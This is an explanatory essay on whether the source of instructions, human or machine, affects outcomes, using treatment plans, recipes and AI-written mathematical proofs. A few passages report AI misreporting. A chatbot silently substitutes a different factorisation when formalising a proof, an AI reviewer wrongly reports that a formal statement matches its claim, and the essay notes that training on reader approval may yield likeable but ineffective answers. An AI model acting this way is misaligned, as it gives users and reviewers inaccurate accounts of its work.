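# Does It Matter Whether the Instructions People Follow Come from a Machine or a Human?

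## What the question asks and how origin could make a difference

People often act on instructions they didn't write, and computer programs now write many of them, including treatment plans, work orders, recipes and advice on how to end a quarrel. It is not obvious whether the change of author affects what happens next. Suppose two patients with reflux disease describe the same symptoms and receive identically worded plans, one written by a doctor and the other by a program. Both patients are to take a tablet before breakfast for eight weeks, avoid eating late in the evening, and return if the burning has not stopped by the end of that period. If both follow the plan exactly, it is hard to see how its authorship could affect their symptoms.

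The patients may not follow the plan exactly. The one with the program's plan may trust it less and stop after a week, or he may trust it more because the program answered at midnight and did not rush him. The example also assumes that the two texts are identical, but doctors and programs will write different plans across a thousand patients.

"Instructions" here means any text or speech that directs someone to do something, including recipes, medical advice, plans and work orders. The source is the person or machine that produced them. The outcome is what results from following them, and it can be defined narrowly or widely. The narrow outcome is whether the instructions achieve their aim, such as clearing up a patient's reflux. The wide outcome also includes effects on the follower and on other people, such as whether the patient understands his illness afterward, or whether several thousand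 people with the same plan all go to the clinic in week nine. Two people can disagree about whether origin matters simply because one means the narrow outcome and the other means the wide one.

### The screening-off claim

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's idea of screening off gives a precise form to the view that only the content counts. One fact screens off another when it makes the other irrelevant to a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses the standard example of a barometer. Falling mercury predicts a storm only because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury, and breaking the barometer doesn't change the chance of a storm.

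For instructions, the claim is that the source is like the mercury:

P(outcome | text, execution, circumstances, source) = P(outcome | text, execution, circumstances)

The vertical bar means "given". The text is the wording of the plan. Execution is what the follower does, including the missed doses and late suppers. Circumstances are whatever else affects the result, such as how bad the reflux was at the start. On the left-hand side, the person making the prediction also knows who or what wrote the plan, and the equals sign means that knowing this does not change the prediction.

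For the narrow outcome this is nearly trivial. Researchers who model causes commonly assume the causal Markov condition, which says that once a thing's direct causes are fixed, it is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. The direct causes of healing are the tablets, the meals and the state of the patient's body, and whoever wrote the plan can affect healing only through them. The circumstances also include any belief that a doctor is looking after the patient. Someone might object that this belief makes patients feel better, so authorship works on them directly, but the equation holds again once the belief is on the list of circumstances. Any other exception can be added in the same way, which keeps the claim true but leaves it with very little content.

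The same reasoning applies to the text of a treatment plan. If we know exactly which tablets the patient swallowed, when he took them and what he ate, knowing the plan's wording doesn't improve the forecast any more than knowing its source does. But nobody concludes that a plan's contents make no difference, so this reasoning shows little about whether its source matters.

Applying the equation to real records also requires complete descriptions. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness*, point out that screening off can fail when the description of the causes leaves something out. They also prove that, in a fairly general setting, if several causes jointly screen one event off from another, no single cause does so alone. So even if text, execution and circumstances together make the source irrelevant, the text by itself generally will not. If a medical record contains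 only the plan and a tick for "took the tablets", the source would probably still have some predictive value, because the tick doesn't distinguish patients who took every dose on time from those who took most of them.

### Routes from source to outcome

The equation concerns what the source adds once everything else is known. It leaves open how far the source shapes everything else. If the screening-off claim holds, the probability of the outcome given only the source comes apart into two factors:

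P(outcome | source) = Σ P(outcome | text, execution, circumstances) × P(text, execution, circumstances | source)

The sum runs over every combination of text, execution and circumstances. In each term, only the second factor still includes the source.

Some invented figures show how much origin could still matter. Suppose the reflux plan heals 80 percent of the patients who follow it in full and 30 percent of those who give up early, whoever wrote it. Suppose also that 70 percent follow it in full when they believe it comes from a doctor, and 50 percent when they believe it comes from a program. Then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65 percent of the first group heal, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55 percent of the second. Although the text is identical and the screening-off equation holds, ten fewer patients in every hundred heal when they believe the plan comes from a program.

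That example uses only one route, execution. There are at least five:

1. The source affects which text gets written. A doctor who has examined the patient and a program that has three typed sentences to go on will often produce different plans. The process that shaped the adviser matters too: if developers train a program on which answers readers like, it may come to produce likeable answers, whether or not they work.
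2. The source is evidence about whether to trust the text. Most patients cannot check a dose for themselves. What they can sometimes find out is how often advice from this doctor or this program has turned out well. The name on the plan does not make the plan any sounder, but it can reasonably change what a reader expects of it.
3. The source affects how people carry the instructions out, or whether they do so at all. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* treats patients' trust in the physician and in the decision as a key determinant of whether they stick to recommended care. Patients who doubt a recommendation may look for a second opinion, put off treatment or never start it.
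4. The source affects how many other people follow the same instructions. A doctor sees some dozens of patients a day, while a program can hand one plan to a million people. If the plan contains a mistake, the mistake turns up everywhere at once. Even sound instructions can fail this way, as when every driver in a city takes the same detour.
5. The source may affect what becomes of the follower. A patient who can ask why, and gets an answer from someone who knows him, may learn something that a patient who merely complies does not. Where the advice is moral, some people would say that working it out for oneself was part of the point.

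The last of these belongs only to the wide sense of "outcome". It does not appear in the equation when "outcome" means healing, so someone who cares only about that narrow sense can fairly set it aside. The other four affect the narrow outcome through the second factor, and they can do so without machine-made words having any mysterious property.

### The fixed-text comparison and the replacement of an adviser

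People often confuse two ways of testing whether the source of instructions matters. A fixed-text comparison keeps the words the same and changes only the stated source. Any difference in behaviour or results is then a label effect, caused by what people believe about the source. The other test replaces a human adviser with a machine and lets each write its own instructions. The total difference, including any caused by the change in content, is the replacement effect.

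Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested a situation close to the case of the two patients. Their 2,280 participants read short exchanges in which someone asks a medical question (about reflux disease, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or giving up smoking) and gets an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but some participants believed that a physician had written them, some that an AI chatbot had, and some that the two had worked together. The researchers acknowledge that their design sets aside any real difference in quality between human and machine advice. This means that only the label can explain a difference between the groups, but also that the results can't show whether a hospital should bring in the chatbot. Participants were also rating advice given to strangers, which doesn't show whether they would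 follow such advice themselves or how they would fare if they did.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the total effect of a cause from its direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). The total effect is what changes when someone sets the cause to a new value and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is what changes when the intermediate steps stay fixed. In Pearl's example of hiring discrimination, a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of another race and everything else had been the same. An applicant's sex or race may also have affected her qualifications, but the court isn't asking about that effect. The fixed-text comparison corresponds to the direct effect, with the adviser's text held fixed as the applicant's qualifications are in Pearl's example. The replacement effect corresponds to the total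 effect.

The replacement effect can be zero even when the label effect is not. In the invented example, suppose the program writes a better plan of its own, one that heals 90 percent of those who follow it in full and 40 percent of those who give up. Half of its patients still give up, so they heal at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65 percent, the same as the doctor's patients. The replacement effect is therefore zero, but the label effect is still a loss of ten points, which the better plan happens to cancel. A psychologist could correctly report that the program's name does harm, and a hospital manager could correctly report that the healing rate did not change after the switch.

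The label's effect can also depend on which text carries it. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment has a direct effect if aspirin is held at some positive dose, but none if it is held at its pre-treatment level of zero. Similarly, if a plan heals people just as well when they give up halfway, the label would have no effect on healing, however much the program's name discouraged people from following the plan. A researcher who holds the text fixed must therefore choose between the one the doctor would have written, the one the program would have written, and a third that neither would have written. A result for one may not apply to the others.

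A label can also change what readers believe about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, discuss studies in which people read about an imaginary country that is either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". Readers told that it is a democracy also revise their guess about where it is. Likewise, a reader who sees "from your doctor" may assume that somebody examined the patient or will answer for a mistake. Whether this spoils a fixed-text comparison depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to learn whether people mind machine authorship as such, the extra assumptions confound the result, and Dafoe and colleagues advise researchers to check for them by asking participants about things that the label ought not to change. But the assumptions are part of the effect when a study asks what happens if a clinic changes the name at the top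 of the page, because real patients make them too.

Replacing the adviser comes closer to the practical decision, but the result is specific to one program and one set of doctors, and a new version of the program may reverse it. The test also doesn't show which route caused any difference. Researchers have to assign the adviser themselves, ideally at random, because people who choose to consult a program probably differ from people who choose a doctor, and ordinary records mix that difference with the adviser's effect. Neither test, at the usual scale of a few hundred or a few thousand separate participants, would detect what happens when a million people follow the same plan.

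Some researchers vary both who wrote a text and what readers are told about who wrote it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, call the first the "source" and the second the "label". They took 50 pieces of relationship advice from people and 50 from GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), a machine-learning system that learns from text and produces text. Each reader saw a random handful, all labelled human, all labelled AI or all unlabelled. The researchers could therefore test the effect of the label on the same texts, and compare human and GPT-4 texts under the same label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) uses a similar design. In the relationship study, both the people and the model had been told to sound human, and Festor and colleagues picked the texts that earlier readers had found most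 human-sounding. That presumably helps to keep the labels believable, but it means that the study does not compare everyday human advice with everyday machine advice.

### How rough the two categories are

In some studies, the label does not match the text's actual source. The medical answers that Reis and colleagues used were drafted by ChatGPT, then edited and supplemented by a physician, so they had mixed authorship under every label. In *Do as AI say*, where physicians judged advice on chest X-rays, human experts had written all of the advice, including the advice labeled as AI. These mismatches do not undermine a comparison that keeps the text fixed and changes only the label. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes, such designs can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source.

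Other studies deliberately mix human and machine authorship. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) uses four grades of authorship: human alone, human with AI help, AI with human help, and AI alone. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) uses a model to rework both people's Reddit comments and an LLM's answers, in some versions with guidance from experts. Human and machine advice are also mixed before any study begins, since LLMs learn largely from text that people wrote, and some people now ask an LLM before giving advice.

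When someone claims that instructions from machines are better or worse, it helps to ask which property of the source is supposed to make the difference, such as whether anyone examined the patient, who answers for a mistake, or how many others get the same text. These properties don't divide neatly between humans and machines. A doctor who pastes a program's draft under her own name without reading it changes only the label, whereas checking every dose in the draft against the patient's file changes the odds that the plan is right. "AI-assisted" would be an accurate label in both cases.

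## The recipe analogy and what it shows

The case for ignoring the source of instructions is strongest with recipes. Suppose a cook has two sponge cake recipes that match word for word, one written by a baker and the other by a program. If the cook uses the same flour, eggs and oven each time, nobody should be able to tell which cake came from which recipe.

### The argument

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

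1. How a dish turns out depends only on the ingredients and on what the cook does with them, including such things as the heat of the oven.
2. The text of a recipe gives the ingredients and the steps.
3. So a cook who follows two recipes with the same text, in the same kitchen, uses the same ingredients and carries out the same steps.
4. So two identical recipes give the same dish, whoever wrote them.
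5. Other instructions work like recipes.
6. So the source of instructions makes no difference to what comes of following them.

The first premise applies the screening-off claim to baking and is hard to deny. People who believe that a grandmother's love goes into her cake presumably mean that she does a step differently, such as creaming the butter for longer. The second premise is false as stated, because no recipe contains every step, but the argument may survive a repair. The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because people who bring up recipes usually want a conclusion about something other than cake.

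Step 4 is also limited to identical recipes, so it doesn't imply that a cook with two different recipe cards should ignore who wrote them.

Some people hold the broader view. *AI Recipe Blog Is Evaluated Similarly to a Recipe Blog* (2025) reports a survey in which students at Utah State University commented on recipe blogs written by programs. Several took the view that "a recipe is a recipe", and one wrote that it didn't matter how the recipes came about as long as they were delicious and practical.

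### The genetic fallacy

A defender of the argument can add that anyone who rejects a recipe because of its author commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it is true. Tenants would commit it if they dismissed a warning about a locked fire exit because it came from their landlord, since his being a landlord doesn't show whether the exit is locked. Accepting a claim because of its origin can also be fallacious, as when someone insists that a family recipe must be good because it is old.

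A recipe is a list of commands, and commands are neither true nor false. But a recipe implies a claim, for example that following it will produce a sponge cake for eight people, and the charge of fallacy concerns that claim. "A program wrote this, so the cake will fail" is a bad inference if the program's recipes usually work. It is also bad if the cook has already baked the cake and it was good, because the cake is better evidence than the program's record, whatever that record is.

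An appeal to origin is not fallacious when the origin is evidence. A cook who can't judge from the page whether 20 grams of baking powder is too much can reasonably ask whether the writer has ever made the recipe. Learning the origin can also remove a reason to believe something without giving a reason to disbelieve it. If the cook learns that the writer chose the oven temperature by rolling dice, the temperature might still be right, but the cook no longer has any reason to think so.

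Other objections to an author have nothing to do with the quality of the dish. One of the Utah students refused to use AI recipes under any circumstances, arguing that the technology takes from recipes by real people and competes with those people for advertising money. The student may be wrong about that, but the objection isn't about how the food will turn out, so it can't be an example of the genetic fallacy.

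### Whether the author is part of the recipe

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that the two cards bear the same recipe. In *What Is a Recipe?*, the philosopher Andrea Borghini distinguishes a dish, the food on the plate, from its recipe, which is roughly the repeatable features that would give another dish of the same sort. Realists hold that the ingredients and the procedure determine whether two dishes are instances of one recipe. Borghini objects that chewing gum is still chewing gum even though manufacturers have changed its gum base, sweeteners and softeners, while a "chef's salad" depends on who makes it. He defends a constructivist view, on which a recipe exists partly because a suitably trained cook declares that a dish is, say, fettuccine Alfredo. The declaration isn't enough by itself, since other people also judge whether the dish is close enough to earlier versions.

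For a realist, a recipe's author doesn't matter at all. Borghini thinks people matter a good deal, though usually not the inventor. Nobody knows who invented beer, bread or ketchup, and large communities look after those recipes. The relation between recipe and author varies, however. *Recipes, Their Authors, and Their Names* (Borghini and Gandolini, 2020) classes pizza and salad as "open recipes", which new authors are free to reshape. "Flagship recipes" are at the other end of the classification and are personal renditions whose identity is strongly tied to one author.

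A program could therefore produce the same text as a famous chef without producing the chef's recipe, much as an exact copy of a painting isn't the painter's work. Diners in a blind tasting wouldn't notice the difference. But authorship affects what a dish counts as, and perhaps what it is worth to somebody, so it affects outcomes in the wide sense. Schön (2025), in *Delectable Knowledge-How the Sense of Touch Illuminates the Ontological Status of AI-Recipes*, imagines baking a braided brioche nearly identical to her grandmother's in taste, smell and texture, and still feeling that something is missing. What is missing includes her grandmother's plate and garden and her grandfather's accordion, which no recipe could supply, whether a person or a program wrote it.

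The argument can avoid most of this dispute. In *Seven Philosophical Questions about Recipes*, Borghini distinguishes between conceiving of recipes as procedures for reaching an end result and as culinary items. Comparing recipes with treatment plans and work orders requires only the first conception.

### Why recipes are easy to judge

The fifth premise, that other instructions work like recipes, needs more attention. Haduong, Gao and Smith (2024), in *Risks and NLP Design*, treat recipes as one kind of "procedural document", a set of instructions that a person follows to complete a real task without supervision. Such documents have a clear measure of success, which is whether the person completed the task. The researchers sort them by the risk of harm and by the expertise the task requires. Heart surgery is high on both, while laundry carries little risk even when a delicate fabric calls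 for some knowledge. Home cooking is fairly low on both.

Recipes have several other convenient features, which are easier to see next to a plan that lacks them. Suppose an investor receives a ten-year plan for her $100,000 in savings. Under the plan, she puts the money into two named funds, rebalances them every January and otherwise sells nothing.

A cook can test a recipe before relying on it for a wedding, and a failed sponge wastes only a few eggs and an afternoon. The investor can try her plan only once, and doing so takes ten years and puts her savings at risk. She could look at how the plan would have done over the previous ten years, but the author may have picked those two funds because they did well in that period. She has to commit before she has seen a result of her own, so what she knows about the author makes up a larger share of her evidence.

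A baking mistake also shows within the hour, when the cake sinks, but a flaw in the investment plan can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the plan's funds charge one percentage point a year more than equally good ones. At 6 percent a year, $100,000 grows to about $179,000 in ten years; at 5 percent, it grows to about $163,000. An investor who ends up with $163,000 sees a gain of more than 60 percent and has no particular reason to suspect that lower fees would have left about $16,000 more.

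Luck also makes the flaw hard to detect. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and are independent from year to year, the ten-year average has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, nearly five times the size of the flaw. So even after ten years, the investor's own result is weak evidence about the plan, and who wrote it and what they charge may be more informative.

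Low stakes, by contrast, make it less valuable to find out the source, even though the source is just as informative. Suppose that a better source would cut the chance of disastrous instructions from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the disaster is a ruined ten-dollar dinner, the better source saves ten cents on average. If it is the loss of the $100,000, the better source saves $1,000. People who ignore the authorship of recipes may have correctly judged that saving ten cents isn't worth the effort of looking into it.

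A cook can also taste the soup and add salt, correcting an error in the recipe before serving. The investor can check her balance every day and still not know what to change. If the balance falls by a fifth in the third year, the plan may be bad or the market may have had a bad year, and selling might be the mistake that the rule against selling is meant to prevent. When people can't correct errors along the way, more depends on the instructions being right at the start.

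A recipe writer also has little to gain from a bad cake. A company that sells stock cubes may print recipes with two cubes where one would do, but this does the diners little harm. The author of an investment plan may earn a commission on the funds in it, and the plan can read just as well either way, so it makes sense to ask who pays the author. The same question applies to a program, since its owner could be earning the same commission.

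These features belong to the task, whether a human or a machine wrote the instructions, and they let people judge the instructions by following them. Some cooking lacks these features too. A jar of home-preserved beans can look and smell fine and still contain the toxin that causes botulism, so the cook can't safely taste and adjust, and the first sign of failure may be a serious illness. Anyone preserving beans has good reason to ask whether the instructions come from people who have tested them for safety.

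### What a written recipe leaves out

Borghini calls recipes "elliptic" because they omit details that the cook has to supply, which he calls the "implicit residue". Writers could put part of this residue into words but leave it out because they think it superfluous. The rest is skill that a cook acquires through apprenticeship. An instruction to knead dough until it is smooth helps only someone with some idea of how smooth dough feels. Schön gives the example of a generated recipe for yeast dumplings that looks right on paper but produces a dough too runny to shape, as the cook discovers when she handles it.

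The gaps can be very large. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com and used it to generate new ones, which consisted only of ingredients and their amounts. An executive chef worked out how to prepare, cook and assemble each burger, and an independent group of chefs followed his instructions.

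At a restaurant in San Francisco, 101 people then rated five of these burgers and a Big Mac on a seven-point scale without knowing which was which. One of the two burgers the researchers had picked as likely to be delicious scored 5.7 for overall liking, compared with 5.3 for the Big Mac. A bean burger they had picked for nutrition scored 3.8.

The high score is evidence that people can enjoy food made from a machine-written list. But the chef supplied every step, so the score doesn't separate the list's merits from the chef's. The comparison with the Big Mac was also uneven. *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026), which appears to describe the same tasting, reports that the chefs' burgers came fresh from the kitchen, while the Big Macs came from McDonald's and waited on a heated tray.

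Gaps don't refute the argument directly, because two identical cards have identical gaps, and if the same cook fills them in the same way, the cakes will still match. (Different cooks may well produce different cakes from one card. Bordini's *The Tastes of a Recipe* even argues against the idea that a recipe is essentially tied to a taste.) The repaired argument therefore needs the extra assumption that the cook fills the gaps without regard to the author.

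Cooks don't always do that. A cook who knows the recipe was her aunt's may know that "a cup" means a particular mug, or she can call her aunt and ask. She can also ask a program questions, but it has no memory of making the cake. Beliefs about the author may also affect how closely a cook follows the text. One student in the Utah survey wrote that they would look harder at the measurements in an AI-generated recipe and be more open to changing them. If they did, the same recipe could produce different cakes depending on who the cook thought wrote it. Workers also adapt instructions from machines.

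Whether such changes help depends on the cook. In Gilbert's *Stirring Up Trouble*, the university's own account of the research, the dietitian Stacy Bevan points out that experienced cooks can find the errors in a recipe and adjust, but that a faulty one "can look good to an inexperienced eye". Inexperienced cooks follow the text more literally, so they repeat more of its errors.

### Tested and untested recipes

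A recipe's text also doesn't show how much testing went into it. Michigan Public's *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly* describes the Leung family, who run the food blog The Woks of Life and test a recipe up to 40 times. All four of them have to approve it before it goes online. A generated recipe may look the same on the page even though nobody has cooked it.

Borghini would call an untried recipe a "recipe-in-potency", something close to a recipe but not yet one. The description applies equally to untried recipes written by people. A restaurant could cook a generated recipe 40 times before putting it on the menu, and a blogger could publish one she has never made. Knowing who wrote a recipe matters much less to a cook who knows how thoroughly someone has tested it, but cooks usually don't know that. Schön points out that people assume someone has tried the recipes in a cookbook,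 but they have no such assurance about a new answer from a program.

Some of the Utah students expected generated recipes to be decent because programs draw on existing ones. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested the combination, even if each original recipe was tested. Baking soda works in a cake with buttermilk because buttermilk is acidic. If a program takes the soda from that recipe and ordinary milk from another, the new cake may not rise, even though both ingredients come from cakes that did.

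Studies of readers can't show how often this happens, because nobody has to cook the recipes. In late 2023 the Utah researchers randomly assigned 948 students to look at one of two recipe blogs, without telling them beforehand whether AI was involved. Students in a food course had written one blog. GPT-4 wrote the recipes for the other, using dish titles the researchers chose. The researchers edited some of GPT-4's introductions but didn't change the ingredients, amounts or cooking times, and they didn't cook any of the dishes.

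Readers gave the two blogs nearly the same ratings out of five for how easy the recipes were to prepare (4.13 for the students' blog and 4.08 for the AI blog) and how quick they were (3.69 and 3.62). The AI blog scored slightly higher on whether readers planned to cook the recipes (3.57 against 3.45), but the difference was not statistically significant. The students' blog scored significantly higher only on being budget-friendly (4.14 against 4.02). The researchers attributed this to dishes they had chosen themselves, some of which called for salmon.

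Because these are ratings of texts, a recipe with twice the right amount of salt could have earned the same scores for ease and speed. In the survey, about 43 percent of students said that knowing a blog was AI-generated would not affect their use of it, and another 43 percent said they would be less willing to use it. Many wanted a person to have tried the recipe first. One was happy to rely on four or five stars from human reviewers, which would help if the reviewers had cooked the dish.

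*Would you trust an AI chef?* (2024), hosted by the University of Oxford, reports a study in which two groups read the same recipes but believed they came from different sources. In February 2024, 201 people in the UK imagined preparing a meal for guests and read four recipes: a traditional Negroni cocktail, a white Negroni, a traditional lasagne, and a lasagne with tomato jam and bacon. Half of the participants believed the recipes came from a cookbook, and half believed AI had generated them. The researchers had in fact taken all four from websites.

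The label did not significantly affect participants' trust in the instructions for the traditional versions, but they trusted the unusual versions less when they thought AI had written them. The label had no significant effect on how good they expected the result to taste and smell, or on their willingness to use the recipe, though a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

These participants may not have committed the genetic fallacy. Most people who know lasagne can tell whether a standard recipe looks right, but tomato jam is outside their experience, so it matters more whether anybody has tried the recipe. The researchers suggest that people may think of cookbook recipes as tested and AI recipes as untested. If so, the study can't show whether participants would still have minded the AI if they had known that someone had tested both recipes.

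Tastings are better evidence about the food, but there are few of them. Michigan Public mentions one from 2022, in which a chocolate cake made from a recipe by GPT-3, a language model, baked well but lost a blind test to a food writer's cake, which tasters found moister and less sweet. The test compared only two cakes and GPT-3 is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

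Another difference is that a printed recipe stays the same, while a program may write a new one each time. Haduong and colleagues asked a 2022 version of GPT-3 to answer 60 questions about recipes. Cooks with professional training and ordinary readers judged its answers about as good as human ones. The researchers then generated ten answers to each question, and the answers were inconsistent for 75 percent of the questions. Some answers were that ordinary flour could replace almond flour in one recipe, and others were that it could not. The amount of sesame seed for half a cup of tahini ranged from two tablespoons to a cup and a half. Newer models may well be more consistent. But if a friend recommends "the lasagne I got from the chatbot", her good dinner is evidence for the recipe she received, and someone who types in the same request may receive a different one.

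The best-known failure of machine-written recipes came in 2023, from an automatic meal planner offered by the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave. Some of its recipes were just unappetising, such as a vegetable stir-fry with Oreo biscuits. But when a user entered household chemicals as ingredients, it produced a recipe that would have created a toxic gas. The company then added a warning that no person had reviewed the recipes and that users should use their own judgment.

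Schön thinks users came to no harm because they knew enough to recognise the danger. She also argues that a language model is a tool, and that blaming it for a failed dish is like blaming the pan for a burnt dinner. But unlike a pan, a language model proposes what to cook. The mixture would have been just as dangerous in a recipe by a human, and a reader who knew some chemistry could have rejected it without asking who wrote it. The warning leaves readers to judge whether a recipe is safe, even if they know no chemistry. According to Michigan Public, another recipe generator, DishGen, returns an error message instead of a recipe if the user enters ingredients that could be toxic together.

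## What the source tells a reader who cannot fully check the instructions

A shopper who knows no chemistry cannot do much with a supermarket's advice to use her own judgment about recipes from its meal planner. She can still ask how often the planner produces dangerous recipes. How useful the answer is depends on what else she can find out before cooking.

### Two sources and one check

Suppose 95 percent of the treatment plans from source A are sound, compared with 70 percent of those from source B. Either source could be a doctor or a program. A patient who has no way to check a plan can be 95 percent confident that it is sound if it came from A, and 70 percent confident if it came from B.

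Now suppose the patient shows the plan to a pharmacist, who approves 90 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an approved plan is sound:

P(sound | approved) = P(approved | sound) × P(sound) / P(approved)

Out of 1,000 plans from A, 950 are sound. The pharmacist approves 855 of these and 10 of the 50 unsound ones, so 98.8 percent of the plans she approves are sound. Out of 1,000 plans from B, she approves 630 sound ones and 60 unsound ones, so 91.3 percent of the plans she approves are sound.

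| What the patient knows | Chance that A's plan is sound | Chance that B's plan is sound | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the source | 95% | 70% | 25 |
| The pharmacist approved it | 98.8% | 91.3% | 7.5 |
| The pharmacist rejected it | 70.4% | 22.6% | 47.8 |
| A perfect check approved it | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the third row, where the pharmacist rejects a plan, the source matters more than it did before she looked. A rejected plan from A is still more likely to be sound than not, so a second opinion may be worth getting, but a rejected plan from B should probably be discarded.

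If the check is perfect, an approved plan is sound no matter who wrote it. B's patient is still worse off because 30 of every 100 plans from B fail the check, and he then has to ask for another.

The source matters less when the check is better, which is easier to see in odds. A's plans start at odds of 19 to 1 in favour of being sound, and B's at 7 to 3. Approval multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, for either source, so they rise to 85.5 to 1 for A and 10.5 to 1 for B. A better check has a larger multiplier, and as the multiplier grows, the probability that an approved plan is sound approaches 100 percent for both sources, closing the gap between them.

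When both sources are poor, a check can widen the gap between them. If only 10 percent of one source's plans are sound and 1 percent of another's, the pharmacist's approval raises the figures to about 33 and 4 percent, and the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 29. If a and b are the two starting odds, the gap is widest at a multiplier of 1/√(ab) and narrows above that. For A and B that value is about 0.15. Any useful check has a multiplier above 1, so every improvement in the check narrows the gap between A and B.

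A small gap can still matter if failure is serious. Among approved plans, 1.2 percent of A's and 8.7 percent of B's are unsound. B's patient therefore faces about seven and a half times the risk that A's patient does, compared with six times before the check.

The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist is equally good at spotting bad plans from both sources. If B's unsound plans are unusually plausible, as they may be when someone has chosen them because they pass such checks, she might approve 60 percent of them. The chance that an approved plan from B is sound then falls to about 78 percent. So unless the check is close to perfect, a patient has to know something about the source to know how far to rely on the check.

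### Verified and unverified proofs

Mathematics has checks close to both ends of the scale. Lean is a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can test every step. If the computer accepts the proof, and the proof contains no placeholders or extra assumptions, the formal theorem holds, whether a professor or a program wrote the proof. Anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

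However, the test covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it matches what the author meant. A flawless proof can establish something slightly different from the claim in the accompanying paper.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results have a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

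Outside researchers have since begun to check the results. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help with a preliminary review of 201 main results. They mostly compared the formal statements with the descriptions in the Lean files, and nobody had independently checked those descriptions against the manuscripts. In one case, the manuscript's theorem gives a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties, but the formal statement doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional, so Lean had certified a weaker theorem than the one in the paper. OpenAI's notes disclosed the omission, but when the researchers gave the whole project to another AI reviewer, it still reported that the formal statement matched the claim.

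Checking the statement is a much smaller job than checking the proof. In that case a reader had to examine 24 of the project's 4,550 definitions and theorems to learn what the formal statement meant. But people and programs both make mistakes when checking statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 formal statements by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* and reviewed each one in depth. Language models then found mistakes in 11 of them.

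In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 197 formal statements from other projects. The best model correctly judged whether a statement matched its source 82.7 percent of the time. A reviewer who called every statement a mismatch would have scored 56 percent. Another model produced part of the answer key, and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the scores are somewhat uncertain.

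Even when the formal statement is right, the certificate doesn't show that the proof people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change.

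Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore largely ignore who wrote the proof, but one who wants to use the four-derivative estimate can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

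For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, readers must rely on expert reading and on what they know about the author. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and that two others depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 more. Those 17 papers are about 2.4 percent of the release, but this is not an error rate, since people had hardly begun to read the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification.

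Repeating a weak check doesn't necessarily make it reliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft that passed twelve rounds of checking by several leading models before an automated referee called OSVerify found an error in it. If each round had an independent 20 percent chance of missing the error, all twelve would miss it about four times in a billion. More likely, the checkers shared a blind spot. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. These are case studies, so they don't show how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

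In the most extreme case, outsiders can't check a result at all. In late October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. Until the pages are released, everyone else can judge the proof only by the reputations of OpenAI and the committee.

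The source also affects whether anyone checks. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the October manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Mathematicians presumably can't read everything that strangers send them, so they may leave a correct proof from an unknown author unread and spend weeks on a worse one from a famous company.

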